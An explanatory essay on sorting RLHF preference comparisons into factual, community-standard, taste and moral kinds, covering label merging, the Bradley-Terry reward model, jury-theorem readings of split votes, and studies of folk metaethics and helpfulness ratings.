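# Sorting human preference comparisons into factual, taste and moral kinds

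## What a preference comparison is and why its kind matters

A preference comparison is a record of one judgment. A person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two answers from a language model and marks which answer is better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these records and use them to adjust how their models respond, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text, a model tends to reproduce whatever patterns the text contained, including unpleasant ones. Comparisons let developers push it toward better answers without writing down in advance what a good answer is.

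A preference dataset records every comparison as the same sort of row: a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Sorting the comparisons means working out which kind each row is. A comparison between two statements of the safe daily dose of a painkiller is factual, because the dose has a correct value whatever the annotators think. A comparison between two poems about a goldfish is a matter of taste, because two people can disagree about them without either being mistaken or needing to give way. A comparison between an answer in favour of legal assisted dying and one against it is moral, because people press their judgments on one another and have no agreed way to settle the matter. There are also community-standard comparisons, such as whether a word is offensive to some group, where the answer depends on what the group actually accepts.

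### From verdict to label

In the goldfish example, from *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows two models' poems side by side and asks which is better. Some interfaces record only that choice. Others also have annotators rate how much better the chosen response is, and then small differences in the scale matter. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used in its early work, which has no tie and so forces annotators to lean one way. People use the tie option when they have it. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that roughly 26% of individual verdicts are ties in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons.

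Annotators' instructions also differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 annotators in five countries were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" for the Community Alignment dataset. More often, annotators work from an external rubric. The same person might correctly judge the same pair differently under the two instructions.

When several people judge one pair, somebody has to merge their verdicts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, used for a dataset of just over 40,000 comparisons at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justified the score in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check claims. Wang and colleagues then kept the three scores closest to one another,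 averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. The three closest scores are the negative ones, and their average rounds to −2, so the label becomes "first answer better" and doesn't show that two annotators firmly preferred the second.

Wang and colleagues dropped a comparison if even the three closest scores were more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. The filter removes both kinds of disagreement, although disagreement about a poem is likely to be subjective, while disagreement about a drug dosage is more likely to mean that someone missed something. Filtering also makes annotators appear to agree more than they did. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89 (a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1) and attribute it partly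 to the filtering.

When annotators disagree, taking a majority vote is simpler than recording the split. MultiPref has four verdicts on each pair, two from experts and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and its official labels follow the majority. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses "soft labels", which record the fraction of annotators who preferred each answer.

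### From labels to a reward model

The merged labels go into the training of a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score high. The usual link between scores and verdicts is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

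Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the difference r_A − r_B into the probability that A wins the comparison. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the probability unchanged.

Training finds the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Each verdict carries a penalty of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's, so the penalty shrinks as the winner's lead grows. If one pair has ten verdicts, seven for A and three for B, and nothing else constrains the scores, the total penalty is 7·log(1 + e^(−d)) + 3·log(1 + e^d), where d is now A's score minus B's. This total is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, at a lead of about 0.85. If developers first reduce the ten verdicts to one majority label for A, a vote of 7 to 3 has the same effect as a vote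 of 10 to 0. The penalties from B's three verdicts disappear, and only the other data and the limits on training keep A's lead from growing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems flatten their labels in this way.

When the formula gives A a 70% chance of winning, that fits two kinds of disagreement. In the first, everybody underneath agrees that A is somewhat better, and each annotator would pick A about 70% of the time and choose B by mistake the rest. In the second, seven people in ten would pick A every time and three would pick B every time. The formula is usually read the first way. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, says the approach implies that people share an unobservable ground truth of which their verdicts are noisy estimates, and she objects that this is wrong where people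 disagree because their values differ. The second reading doesn't fix the score, because the output is still one number per answer, which doesn't show who disagreed or why.

People can use the formula without believing the assumption. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), verdicts also reflect fatigue, ambiguity, expertise and disagreement about values, and the formula is useful because it gives a simple quantity to minimise. That is a fair defence of the formula as a tool, but it leaves open what developers can learn from a 7-to-3 split.

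### One vote of 7 to 3, read three ways

Suppose the ten votes are about the painkiller dose, where one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and each annotator is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If A is correct, the probability of seven votes for A and three for B is 120 × 0.7^7 × 0.3^3. If B is correct, it is 120 × 0.3^7 × 0.7^3. The ratio of the first probability to the second is (0.7/0.3)^4, or about 30. Someone who started with even odds should now put them at about 30 to 1 for A, a probability of about 97%.

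This reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that a majority of independent voters, each more often right than wrong, becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, works out how strong the evidence from a particular vote is. The exponent 4 is the margin in the seven-to-three vote, and under these assumptions only the margin matters, so a vote of 4 to 0 would be equally strong evidence. A vote of 507 to 493 is therefore better evidence than one of 12 to 0, provided the voters are equally competent in both cases. List also corrects Condorcet by showing that the starting odds matter. If there was already reason to think B ten times as likely as A, the seven-to-three vote brings the odds to only about 3 to 1 for A.

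This calculation assumes that annotators are 70% accurate, a figure that matches the share of votes for A only by coincidence. The result is sensitive to this assumption. At 60% accuracy, the odds fall to 5 to 1. Average accuracy can also stay at 70% while annotators favor confident answers. Suppose they are right 80% of the time when the correct answer is the more confident of the two, and 60% of the time when it is the less confident. If A is the more confident answer, its seven votes now give odds of a little under 5 to 1. This bias is a realistic worry, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

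Independence is the harder condition to meet. Keeping annotators apart doesn't guarantee it, because people who never influence one another may still rely on the same evidence or share the same habits of thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. If the seven all copied their verdict from one web page that is right 70% of the time, while the three each worked out the dose alone, the seven count as one voter. The effective vote is then 3 to 1 for B, and the odds are about 5 to 1 that the majority is wrong.

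Now suppose the same ten votes are about the goldfish poems. There is no correct choice between the poems, so the 30 to 1 odds don't apply. The vote is a small poll, and its best estimate is that 70% of people like these annotators prefer A. With ten votes the estimate is rough (a conventional 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%), and it is weak evidence about anyone else unless the annotators are a fair sample. Under the jury assumptions, a vote of 700 to 300 would settle a factual question beyond doubt, but on a question of taste it would only narrow the estimate to between 67% and 73%, and about 30% of people would still prefer B. A language model that gives everybody A serves that 30% badly, and Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can turn even a small gap in scores into a large shift in what the model produces.

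The ten votes on assisted dying are also a poll, and about 70% of people like these annotators favour answer A. The model could argue the majority's side or set out both sides, but either choice depends on a principle about majorities and minorities that the votes do not contain.

The jury sum could perhaps help in principle if moral questions have right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls both the existence and the nature of moral facts controversial, but adds that one need not be a moral realist, since a standard that a society had already settled on would serve. The sum also needs a figure for annotators' accuracy, and moral questions have no agreed answer key from which to get one. The result depends on that figure: if annotators were right 40% of the time, the same 7 to 3 split would favour B by about 5 to 1.

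### What the annotators are there to do

The three readings all assume some reason why an annotator's verdict should count, but developers seldom say outright what that reason is. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for the verdict.

Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They are meant to answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 work on training models to follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and screened annotators partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own.

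Preference comparisons may instead supply *evidence*, either of a fact or of what a community believes or prefers. Designers are irrational if they ignore good evidence, even when they disagree with it. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work in this category because Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

Annotators may instead exercise *authority*, meaning that their verdict counts because of who they are, much as a legislature's vote binds people who think it unwise. A single annotator lacks this authority, but Coyne suggests that a group might acquire it if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the designers consent to be bound by its verdict.

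Each role calls for a different way of running the work. The table condenses Coyne's recommendations, with his sample questions.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to word the question | How to validate | How to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' verdicts | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' own answers; agreement among annotators | A single winner |
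| Evidence of a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement among annotators | A single winner is usually enough |
| Evidence of a community's view | A representative sample, or good judges of what the community thinks | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither agreement nor designers' answers | The share on each side |
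| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither agreement nor designers' answers | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is a starting point |

Habit is most likely to mislead in the validation column. High agreement is a good sign when annotators are all trying to match one target, such as the designers' opinion or the correct dose, though a shared mistake also produces agreement. When annotators are meant to represent a divided public, a pool that always agrees has probably failed to represent it. The same distinction applies to merging votes. A 7-to-3 vote about a fact can reasonably be recorded as "A", but in a vote about a community's standards the 70% is the finding, and recording only the winner loses it.

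The choice of people can change which response wins a comparison. In the preprint *Whose Gold?*, independent researcher Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Jha did not sort these reversals by kind, but the right way to handle a reversal depends on its kind. The experts are more likely to be right about a drug dose, but a graduate degree gives them no special authority on a poem, where a reversal may only mean that the two groups like different things.

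Coyne matches roles to tasks. Judging whether a dosage is correct calls for evidence of fact, and judging whether a lyric is offensive calls for evidence of the community's view. Deciding whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy calls for authority. On style he sides largely with the designers, who he thinks have something like a property right in how their product talks, so a 7-to-3 vote on tone is closer to market research than to an instruction. One can doubt that last step and still accept his practical advice to build separate pipelines instead of running every judgment through one. Separate pipelines cost more, and building them requires first working out what sort of standard, if any, applies to each question.

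## Tests for telling fact, taste and moral judgment apart

Coyne sorts the questions that annotators answer by the standard behind them. For some questions, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, the standard doesn't depend on what anyone believes. For others, such as whether a tone is culturally appropriate, the standard is what a community believes or values. Neither standard can settle a third group of questions, on which reasonable people go on disagreeing. Coyne calls the choice among these "effectively a metaethical question". Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are and whether they can be true.

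This distinction doesn't yet separate taste from moral judgment. The questions that no standard settles include both a chatbot's tone, which Coyne leaves largely to its designers, and whether it should take sides in a political controversy, which he would put to the public. A coder, meaning a person who sorts comparisons into kinds, therefore needs two questions to apply Coyne's distinction and two more to divide what remains:

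1. Would some evidence or proof settle the matter, whatever people think? If so, the comparison is factual.
2. If not, does the actual practice of some group settle it? If so, it is a community-standard comparison.
3. If not, can both sides be right? A yes points to taste and a no to moral judgment.
4. Does each side claim that others should comply? A yes points to moral judgment and a no to taste. If this answer conflicts with the one before it, this one decides.

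The coder applies these tests to whatever would make one answer better than the other, which the topic alone doesn't reveal. For example, who won the 2020 US election has a correct answer, but the vote count doesn't settle whether a chatbot should name the winner or decline to discuss it. It helps to first write down the question that decides which answer is better.

### Would evidence settle it?

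A yes means that there is a correct answer and that anyone who prefers the other one is mistaken, however many people agree with them. Such questions often come up in moral debates. The psychologists Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, say that evidence could in principle show whether low taxation is an efficient way to reach a just and productive society, but arguably not whether ending the life of a terminally ill person in pain is morally defensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) likewise notes that people often disagree about the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects. A comparison between two answers on whether executions reduce the murder rate is therefore factual, even though the surrounding argument is moral.

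A no is less informative. It rules out the factual kind and leaves the other three open.

A coder who takes the question to ask whether evidence is available will file facts that nobody can check under opinion. The word "would" in the question is there to prevent this. In *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments*, Beebe gave students a list of factual claims that included "There is an even number of stars in the universe" and a claim that Julius Caesar drank no wine on his 21st birthday. No evidence on either will ever turn up, but people agree that a count of the stars would settle the first claim.

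If hypothetical evidence counts, someone who believes in moral truths can reply that a perfectly informed and impartial mind could settle the question of assisted dying too. But everybody knows what counting the stars would involve, whereas the two sides on assisted dying have no procedure, even an imaginary one, that both would accept. Much of the argument about the moral kind depends on this difference.

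### Would a group's practice settle it?

Whether a word is offensive or a form of address is polite depends on what the people concerned accept. When a question depends on this, evidence about those people will answer it, and an outsider can be mistaken about the answer.

Whether a group finds a word offensive differs from an ordinary fact, even though a survey can establish what share of its members do. If the group changed its mind, the correct answer would change too, while a safe dose of paracetamol stays the same whatever patients believe about it. Two communities can also have opposite correct answers. And a member's verdict is part of what the developer wants to measure, whereas an annotator's opinion about a dose is only an estimate of the safe dose.

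A scheme with only three kinds hides all this, because the coder has to put a question about a slur into one of them. If the coder labels it "fact", the developer looks for a single right answer and discards the share of people on each side. If the label is "taste", an objection from someone the word targets counts no more than the indifference of someone it doesn't. If the label is "moral", the question seems impossible to resolve, although asking the people concerned would do much to settle it.

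A yes is only useful if the coder also names the group. The instructions for InstructGPT asked annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator who reads this can't tell whether to apply company policy, a personal sense of harm or the standards of some community. Different annotators will choose differently, and their verdicts then answer different questions under one heading. (Whether an answer follows a written policy is a separate matter, which comes up with safety refusals.)

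The practice question gives the wrong answer when a group has a firm custom but the custom doesn't settle what is right. Slavery is the clearest example. In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo assigned each of 384 Americans one of three topics: slavery, votes for women or same-sex marriage. Those given slavery imagined a friend who thinks it is wrong and a second person who thinks it isn't. The second person was either an ordinary student from the participant's own town or someone living in the eighteenth-century United States, where, the text explained, most people accepted slavery. The other two topics followed the same pattern. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two people must be wrong.

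Agreement fell only from 4.84 to 4.62 across the three topics. It should have fallen sharply if practice settled such questions, because the eighteenth-century woman would then be right by the standards of her society. Greater distance between the parties may have more effect. Uttich and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Sarkissian and others in which participants became more willing to say that neither party had to be wrong when one was an extraterrestrial with a very different psychology. For ordinary comparisons, a coder who finds an established practice should still ask whether the people arguing would accept it as an answer. They generally would if the question were whether a word offends a group, but not if it were about slavery.

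### Can both sides be right?

Philosophers call this possibility faultless disagreement. Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement*, traces the term to Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement*, which defines it as a case where one thinker believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In an example from *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Bob says that aubergines are tasty, Margaret says that they are not, and neither seems to be in error.

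Faultless disagreement, in which two people disagree and neither is mistaken, is hard to make sense of. If Margaret believes the exact opposite of what Bob believes, at most one of their beliefs is true. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so at least one of them is mistaken. Kölbel acknowledges a simple argument against faultless disagreement but denies one of its premises. According to Wright, most theorists other than relativists and himself have come to reject the idea as incoherent.

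Relativists say that Bob and Margaret disagree about a single claim whose truth varies with the standards of whoever assesses it. Others say that Bob means only that he likes aubergines and Margaret means only that she doesn't, in which case both are right but they don't disagree. A third view is that they are expressing opposite attitudes rather than stating beliefs.

A coder can classify a disagreement without choosing among these theories, by asking whether either annotator would have to admit an error if both had read carefully and knew everything relevant. If neither would, that suggests the disagreement is a matter of taste. For example, two annotators told to go by personal preference can pick different poems without contradicting each other, because each may be accurately reporting a preference.

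Some factual comparisons can be mistaken for matters of taste, because both sides can be right when the prompt is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks how far London is from Edinburgh, and one answer gives the road distance and the other the straight-line distance. Each is correct on its own reading of the question. The disagreement isn't about taste, and it disappears once the user says which distance they wanted.

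Contested moral questions are harder to classify with this test. Many people will say that both sides can be right about abortion or assisted dying, so a coder who relied on the test alone would label those comparisons as taste.

### Does each side claim that others should comply?

Moral judgments, unlike tastes, make a claim on other people's conduct. Margaret can dislike aubergines without wanting Bob to stop eating them. But someone who thinks assisted dying is wrong wants doctors to refuse it, and someone who thinks it permissible wants the law to allow it, even if both would politely say that there are two sides to the matter.

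This is why the compliance question takes precedence when it conflicts with the previous one. A language model can give each reader the sort of poem they like, and nobody has grounds to complain. But an opponent of assisted dying isn't satisfied by getting a disapproving answer, because they also object to what the model tells everyone else.

The order of the questions matters because people also press one another about factual matters, such as vaccine doses and the shape of the Earth. A demand on others indicates a moral comparison only once evidence and group practice have been ruled out as its basis.

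The compliance question misclassifies praise for good deeds. Nearly all of Goodwin and Darley's participants agreed that anonymously giving a significant share of one's income to charity is morally good. People who call the gift good aren't demanding that others give as much, so the answer to the compliance question is no, even though the judgment is plainly moral.

Judgments about art can be hard to classify as pure taste. People who say that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown usually mean more than that they enjoy Shakespeare more. They may think that someone who disagrees has missed something. When Goodwin and Darley asked whether there could be a correct answer about the two writers, 25% of participants said yes, compared with 4% for whether classical music is better than rock.

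So people who make aesthetic judgments sometimes expect others to agree, but they seldom expect others to act accordingly. Hardly anyone thinks that readers of *The Da Vinci Code* should have to stop reading it. A coder who asks about conduct will therefore still put the comparison under taste. It may be worth recording that the annotators were making a critical judgment, though, because someone who believes that critics can be right would want to know which annotators had read both writers.

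### What people say when asked directly

Psychologists have tried the seemingly convenient shortcut of asking people whether a matter has a correct answer, and their results are a useful check on the four questions.

In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, 50 Princeton students read 26 statements of fact, ethics, social convention and taste. They rated how strongly they agreed with each and labelled it true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then picked five statements the student had strong views on and explained that an earlier participant had sharply disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was, or that the student might be mistaken.

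Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3. Students scored 3 if they called a statement true or false and said the dissenter was mistaken, 1 if they called it an opinion and said neither side need be mistaken, and 2 if their answers were mixed. In a second experiment, with 76 participants, they dropped the true-or-opinion label and asked more plainly whether there can be a correct answer as to whether the statement is true.

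| Kind of statement | Objectivity score, experiment 1 | Objectivity score, experiment 2 | Said there can be a correct answer, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 | 89% |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 | 53% |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 | 64% |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 | 17% |

Participants treated ethical statements as almost as objective as factual ones, and in the second experiment the difference in scores was too small to be statistically reliable. Conventions scored well below ethics and well above taste, which gives some support to treating community standards as a separate kind.

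The last column looks different because it covers all the statements, while the scores cover only those the experimenter picked. In the second experiment, 97% of participants faced disagreement about cheating on a lifeguard exam and 89% about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. Nobody faced disagreement about abortion or assisted dying. The high score for ethics therefore comes from wrongs that almost everyone condemns, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the moral comparisons that give developers trouble.

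Responses varied widely between individual moral statements. In the second experiment, 83% of participants said there could be a correct answer about the bank robbery and 79% about racial discrimination, but only 51% said so about giving to charity, 22% about abortion and 17% about helping a terminally ill friend to die. The last figure is lower than the one for Shakespeare and Dan Brown. Among conventions, 36% saw a correct answer about wearing pyjamas to a seminar and 86% about driving through a red light. Goodwin and Darley explain that traffic rules are essentially arbitrary but very important to follow once a society has set them. Rules of this sort raised the average for conventions above the average for ethics.

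Only 9 of the 76 participants gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements, so few were consistent realists or relativists. Those who based their ethics on a divine being tended to treat ethical statements as more objective. In a third experiment, with 247 students, this was the only factor that predicted such views in all three stories the students read, though only marginally in one of them. Political attitudes did not predict these views.

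Later researchers found that the answers also depend on how one asks. Beebe asked 192 students in Buffalo whether they and someone who disagreed with them could both be correct, or whether at least one must be mistaken. They said that someone must be mistaken for 64% of factual claims, 34% of ethical ones and 10% of matters of taste. When another group first rated how much society disagrees about each claim, the ethical figure fell to 29%. When the person disagreeing was given a name and a major ("Madeline B., a senior biology major"), it rose to 43%. Neither change had a significant effect on answers about facts or taste.

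In more than a third of cases, students said that both parties could be correct about factual claims such as whether Mars is the smallest planet or whether humans evolved from earlier primates. Beebe ranks his claims by how many students insisted that someone was mistaken, and the claim about Caesar's wine, whose truth nobody will ever know, ranks above both human evolution and the causes of global warming. A developer who sorted by these answers would treat well-established but controversial facts as more a matter of opinion than the claim about Caesar.

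The two halves of Goodwin and Darley's score may not measure the same thing. Uttich and colleagues asked separately about disagreement and about truth or opinion, using the same moral topics and seven-point scales, and found a correlation of only 0.27 between the answers, which means each accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other.

*The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* (Hopster, 2019) collects further objections. Surveys record first reactions, which may differ from what people would endorse after reflection. Participants can read the questions in several ways. A person may call a moral statement true and mean only that it is true by her own standards, which many philosophers would not count as objectivity. Researchers also generalise from a few statements to morality as a whole. Hopster adds that people see more room for several correct answers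 when they argue to learn than when they argue to win.

Hopster assumes that the main findings will still hold with better methods, but warns that future research may prove this wrong. Even if they hold, they describe what people think about a question, whereas a coder has to decide what would settle it. The coder should answer the four questions directly and treat annotators' opinions about what would settle a question as background.

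### If moral questions have correct answers

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what people think or do. If they are right, one answer about assisted dying is correct and the other is incorrect, just as with a question about a dose. A realist coder could say that the right reasoning would settle the question whatever people think, and so code every moral comparison as factual.

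Persistent disagreement doesn't refute this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several realist explanations for it: the parties may differ over ordinary facts, be misled by self-interest or prejudice, or have reflected too little. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that secular moral reasoning is still young, so it is too early to give up on agreement. On this account, assisted dying resembles an unsolved problem in science.

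It is better to define the moral kind by the lack of an agreed way to settle the question than by the claim that moral realism is false. Relying on that claim would make every sorted dataset depend on a dispute that philosophers haven't resolved. A realist can accept the first definition, because she can believe that one side is right about assisted dying and still grant that the two sides have no shared procedure for finding out which.

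The definition also requires weaker assumptions than many arguments against moral realism, which often rely on disagreement that would persist even if everyone were fully informed and reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that confident estimates of how much moral disagreement is of this kind may be premature. A coder using this definition only has to establish that no agreed procedure exists now.

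Whose agreement counts is harder to say. Some people believe that the Earth is 6,000 years old and reject the methods by which geologists date rocks. If their dissent were enough to remove an agreed procedure, the age of the Earth would lose its place among the facts. So the agreement has to be among people who study the subject. (Facts in political dispute raise further difficulties, because there the parties may not accept one another's experts.)

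Ethicists have no method for settling disagreements comparable to rock dating. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree even about what makes an action right, since utilitarians judge actions by how much good they do and Kantians judge them by principles of duty. Some studies cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy find clear majorities among ethicists on several applied questions, but the ethicists in the minority don't regard being outnumbered as proof that they are wrong.

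Moral claims that nearly everyone accepts fit the definition badly. Almost all ethicists agree that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children, but they don't agree on how to prove these claims. By the definition, a comparison between an answer that condemns neglecting a baby and one that defends it is moral, but a vote for the second answer is far more likely to be a slip or a joke than one side of a reasonable dispute. It makes sense to label such comparisons moral but uncontested, and to check verdicts on them against the accepted answer, as with factual comparisons.

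The boundary also moves over time, because the label describes the state of a dispute at a particular date. A coder in 1800 would have had to call slavery contested, since people then argued intensely about it.

Finally, a realist might object that the definition is neutral about moral truth but the treatment that follows from it isn't. Coyne says that developers should not treat annotators' verdicts as evidence on questions that no standard settles, but if there is a truth about assisted dying, ten thoughtful people's votes might be some evidence of it. That is correct in principle, but nobody can say how strong the evidence is without a standard to check the votes against, and realism doesn't provide one. Some realists also concede that certain contested moral questions have no correct answer, because the terms are vague or because the values involved can't be weighed on a single scale.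 The definition therefore works for sorting, as long as nobody treats it as a theory of morality.

### Four comparisons

Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, and one answer gives 408 and the other 398. Multiplying the numbers shows that 408 is correct, even if eight out of ten annotators choose 398. The comparison is therefore factual, and the coder doesn't need to apply any further tests.

When a user asks for a poem about a goldfish and both answers are competent, choosing between them is a matter of taste. No evidence would show which is better, and no group's practice settles it, because the user didn't ask for a poem in, say, a magazine's house style. Two readers can prefer different poems without either being wrong. One may think the other has a poor ear, but neither expects the other to act differently.

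**A slur in a song lyric.** A student wants to quote a line from a song in an essay. One answer prints the slur in the line, the other replaces it with dashes, and the annotator has to say which is less offensive. This depends only on how people take the word, and a survey of the people it targets can settle it, at least for that group, so this is a community-standard comparison. They may accept the word from the singer and object to it from a chatbot, so the survey has to describe the actual use. If they split 60 to 40, the split is the answer. If the annotator agrees that the word offends and is deciding whether the student should see it anyway, the comparison becomes a moral judgment about what people owe one another, which a survey of who takes offence can't settle.

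**Advice on assisted dying.** A user writes that a terminally ill friend in terrible pain has asked for help to die. One answer says that helping could be right and the other says that it would be wrong. Both describe the law correctly, so a lawyer could not settle the disagreement. A poll showing a national majority for one side would not convince the minority that it was mistaken. Many people would probably say that both sides can be right, since 83% of Goodwin and Darley's participants saw no correct answer, and that points towards taste. But supporters want the friend to be free to get help and opponents want everyone to refuse it, so the comparison is moral.

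## Helpfulness and other comparisons that turn on several qualities at once

The four tests assume that one question decides which answer is better, but real answers usually differ in more than one way. For example, one may state the law on assisted dying correctly but coldly, while the other is kind but gets the law wrong. Before applying the tests to such a pair, a coder has to decide whether to label the prompt, the pair of answers, or each difference between the answers.

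### Choosing what to label

Labelling prompts takes the least work, because one label covers every pair of answers to the same prompt, but it is also the least reliable option. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" with one answer that starts from sunlight and another that tells the reader to imagine a flashlight. If both explanations are correct and one simply goes deeper, no experiment can show which is better, and a reader who wants the full physics and a reader who wants a quick picture can each be right. The comparison is then a matter of taste, but a coder who goes by the prompt will call it factual because the question is about physics.

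The prompt can also make a factual comparison look moral. Suppose a student asks for an essay defending abortion rights. Both answers argue the case equally well in similar prose, but one supports it with a statistic that the model made up. The subject is moral, but the essays differ only in whether a statistic is real, which anyone can look up. Annotators who chose the essay with the invented statistic probably just didn't check it, but if the developer files the pair as moral, a split vote will look like an honest difference of opinion.

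Comparisons from a single prompt can even depend on different qualities. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer each legal question from the same set of passages, which gives six pairs of answers per question. The preference in one pair may depend on whether a model answered at all, and in another on whether it got the law right, so no single label on the question would fit both pairs.

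Labelling the pair solves this problem only when one difference decides the comparison. If the two abortion essays take opposite sides and one also invents a statistic, the coder has to label each difference, marking the side taken as moral and the statistic as factual. If all the differences are of one kind, the pair gets that label. Otherwise, the coder labels the pair mixed and keeps the list of labelled differences.

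Two answers can differ in hundreds of words, so the coder also needs a rule for which differences to list. One workable rule is to list a difference only if a careful reader would prefer one answer over the other if they were otherwise identical. This rule includes invented statistics but usually excludes missing commas. Ideally, the coder should make the list before looking at which answer won, because it is easy to find a flattering reason for a winner.

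### Why "more helpful" is not one kind

Developers often ask annotators which answer is more helpful. The word covers correctness, completeness, length, tone and fit to the user, and the tests classify these differently. Correctness is factual. Completeness is factual to the extent that the user's purpose determines what they need. For example, an answer about painkillers that omits the maximum daily dose is incomplete. How much background to add beyond that is a matter of taste. Length is usually a matter of taste too, unless the user asked for a specific length, such as 100 words, which can be checked by counting. Tone is a matter of taste when one reader likes jokes and another doesn't, but whether a form of address is rude depends on a community's standards.

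Fit to the user depends on facts that the comparison may not contain. Pitis and colleagues point out that the better answer to a medical question can depend on whether a doctor asked it. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under some other context, such as a different criterion or a different situation for the user. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student with a nutrition project needs nutritional facts and some history, while a student entering a business competition needs the effects on the food industry. A small reward model that saw no context picked the intended winner 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the criterion in front of it, the figure was 87%. (A prompt that leaves such things open is underspecified, which coders should record separately.)

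*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest measurements of how these qualities combine. It is an earlier dataset from the NVIDIA group that made HelpSteer3-Preference. At least three annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness, which the guidelines describe as an overall quality rating. The finished dataset has 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

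| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.94 means correctness scores account for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness scores. In the group's previous dataset, whose answers came from a weaker model, the correlation was 0.85. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more once nearly all answers are coherent, as they were in the newer dataset, where the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4.

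The correctness rating in these figures measures more than factual accuracy. It includes completeness, so an accurate answer loses points if it omits necessary details, and an answer that attempts the wrong task scores 0. The rating therefore partly measures how well the answer suits the request, and its correlation with helpfulness doesn't show that helpfulness is almost entirely factual. The scores may also have influenced one another, because the same annotator gave all of them. Someone who likes an answer may rate its accuracy generously, which would raise the correlation even if accuracy had little to do with why they liked it.

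The correlation also covers all the answers in the dataset, whereas a preference comparison involves two answers to one prompt. If both are correct, a preference between them must rest on something else. In one example from the guidelines, the user supplies a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" One answer is "No" and the other is a full sentence with the same meaning. Both score 4 for correctness, but "No" scores 4 for helpfulness and the sentence scores 3. Brevity would normally be a matter of taste, but here the user specified the form of the answer, so there is some factual basis for preferring "No".

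Filtering may also have strengthened the link with correctness. As with HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues dropped the samples on which annotators disagreed most, here about 10%, which probably removed some of the comparisons in which taste mattered most.

Length could matter a great deal in individual comparisons even though the correlation for verbosity is only 0.06. If extra detail helps as often as it hurts, the two effects cancel out and the correlation is close to zero. Wang and colleagues instead take the low correlation as a sign that wordiness had little influence on annotators.

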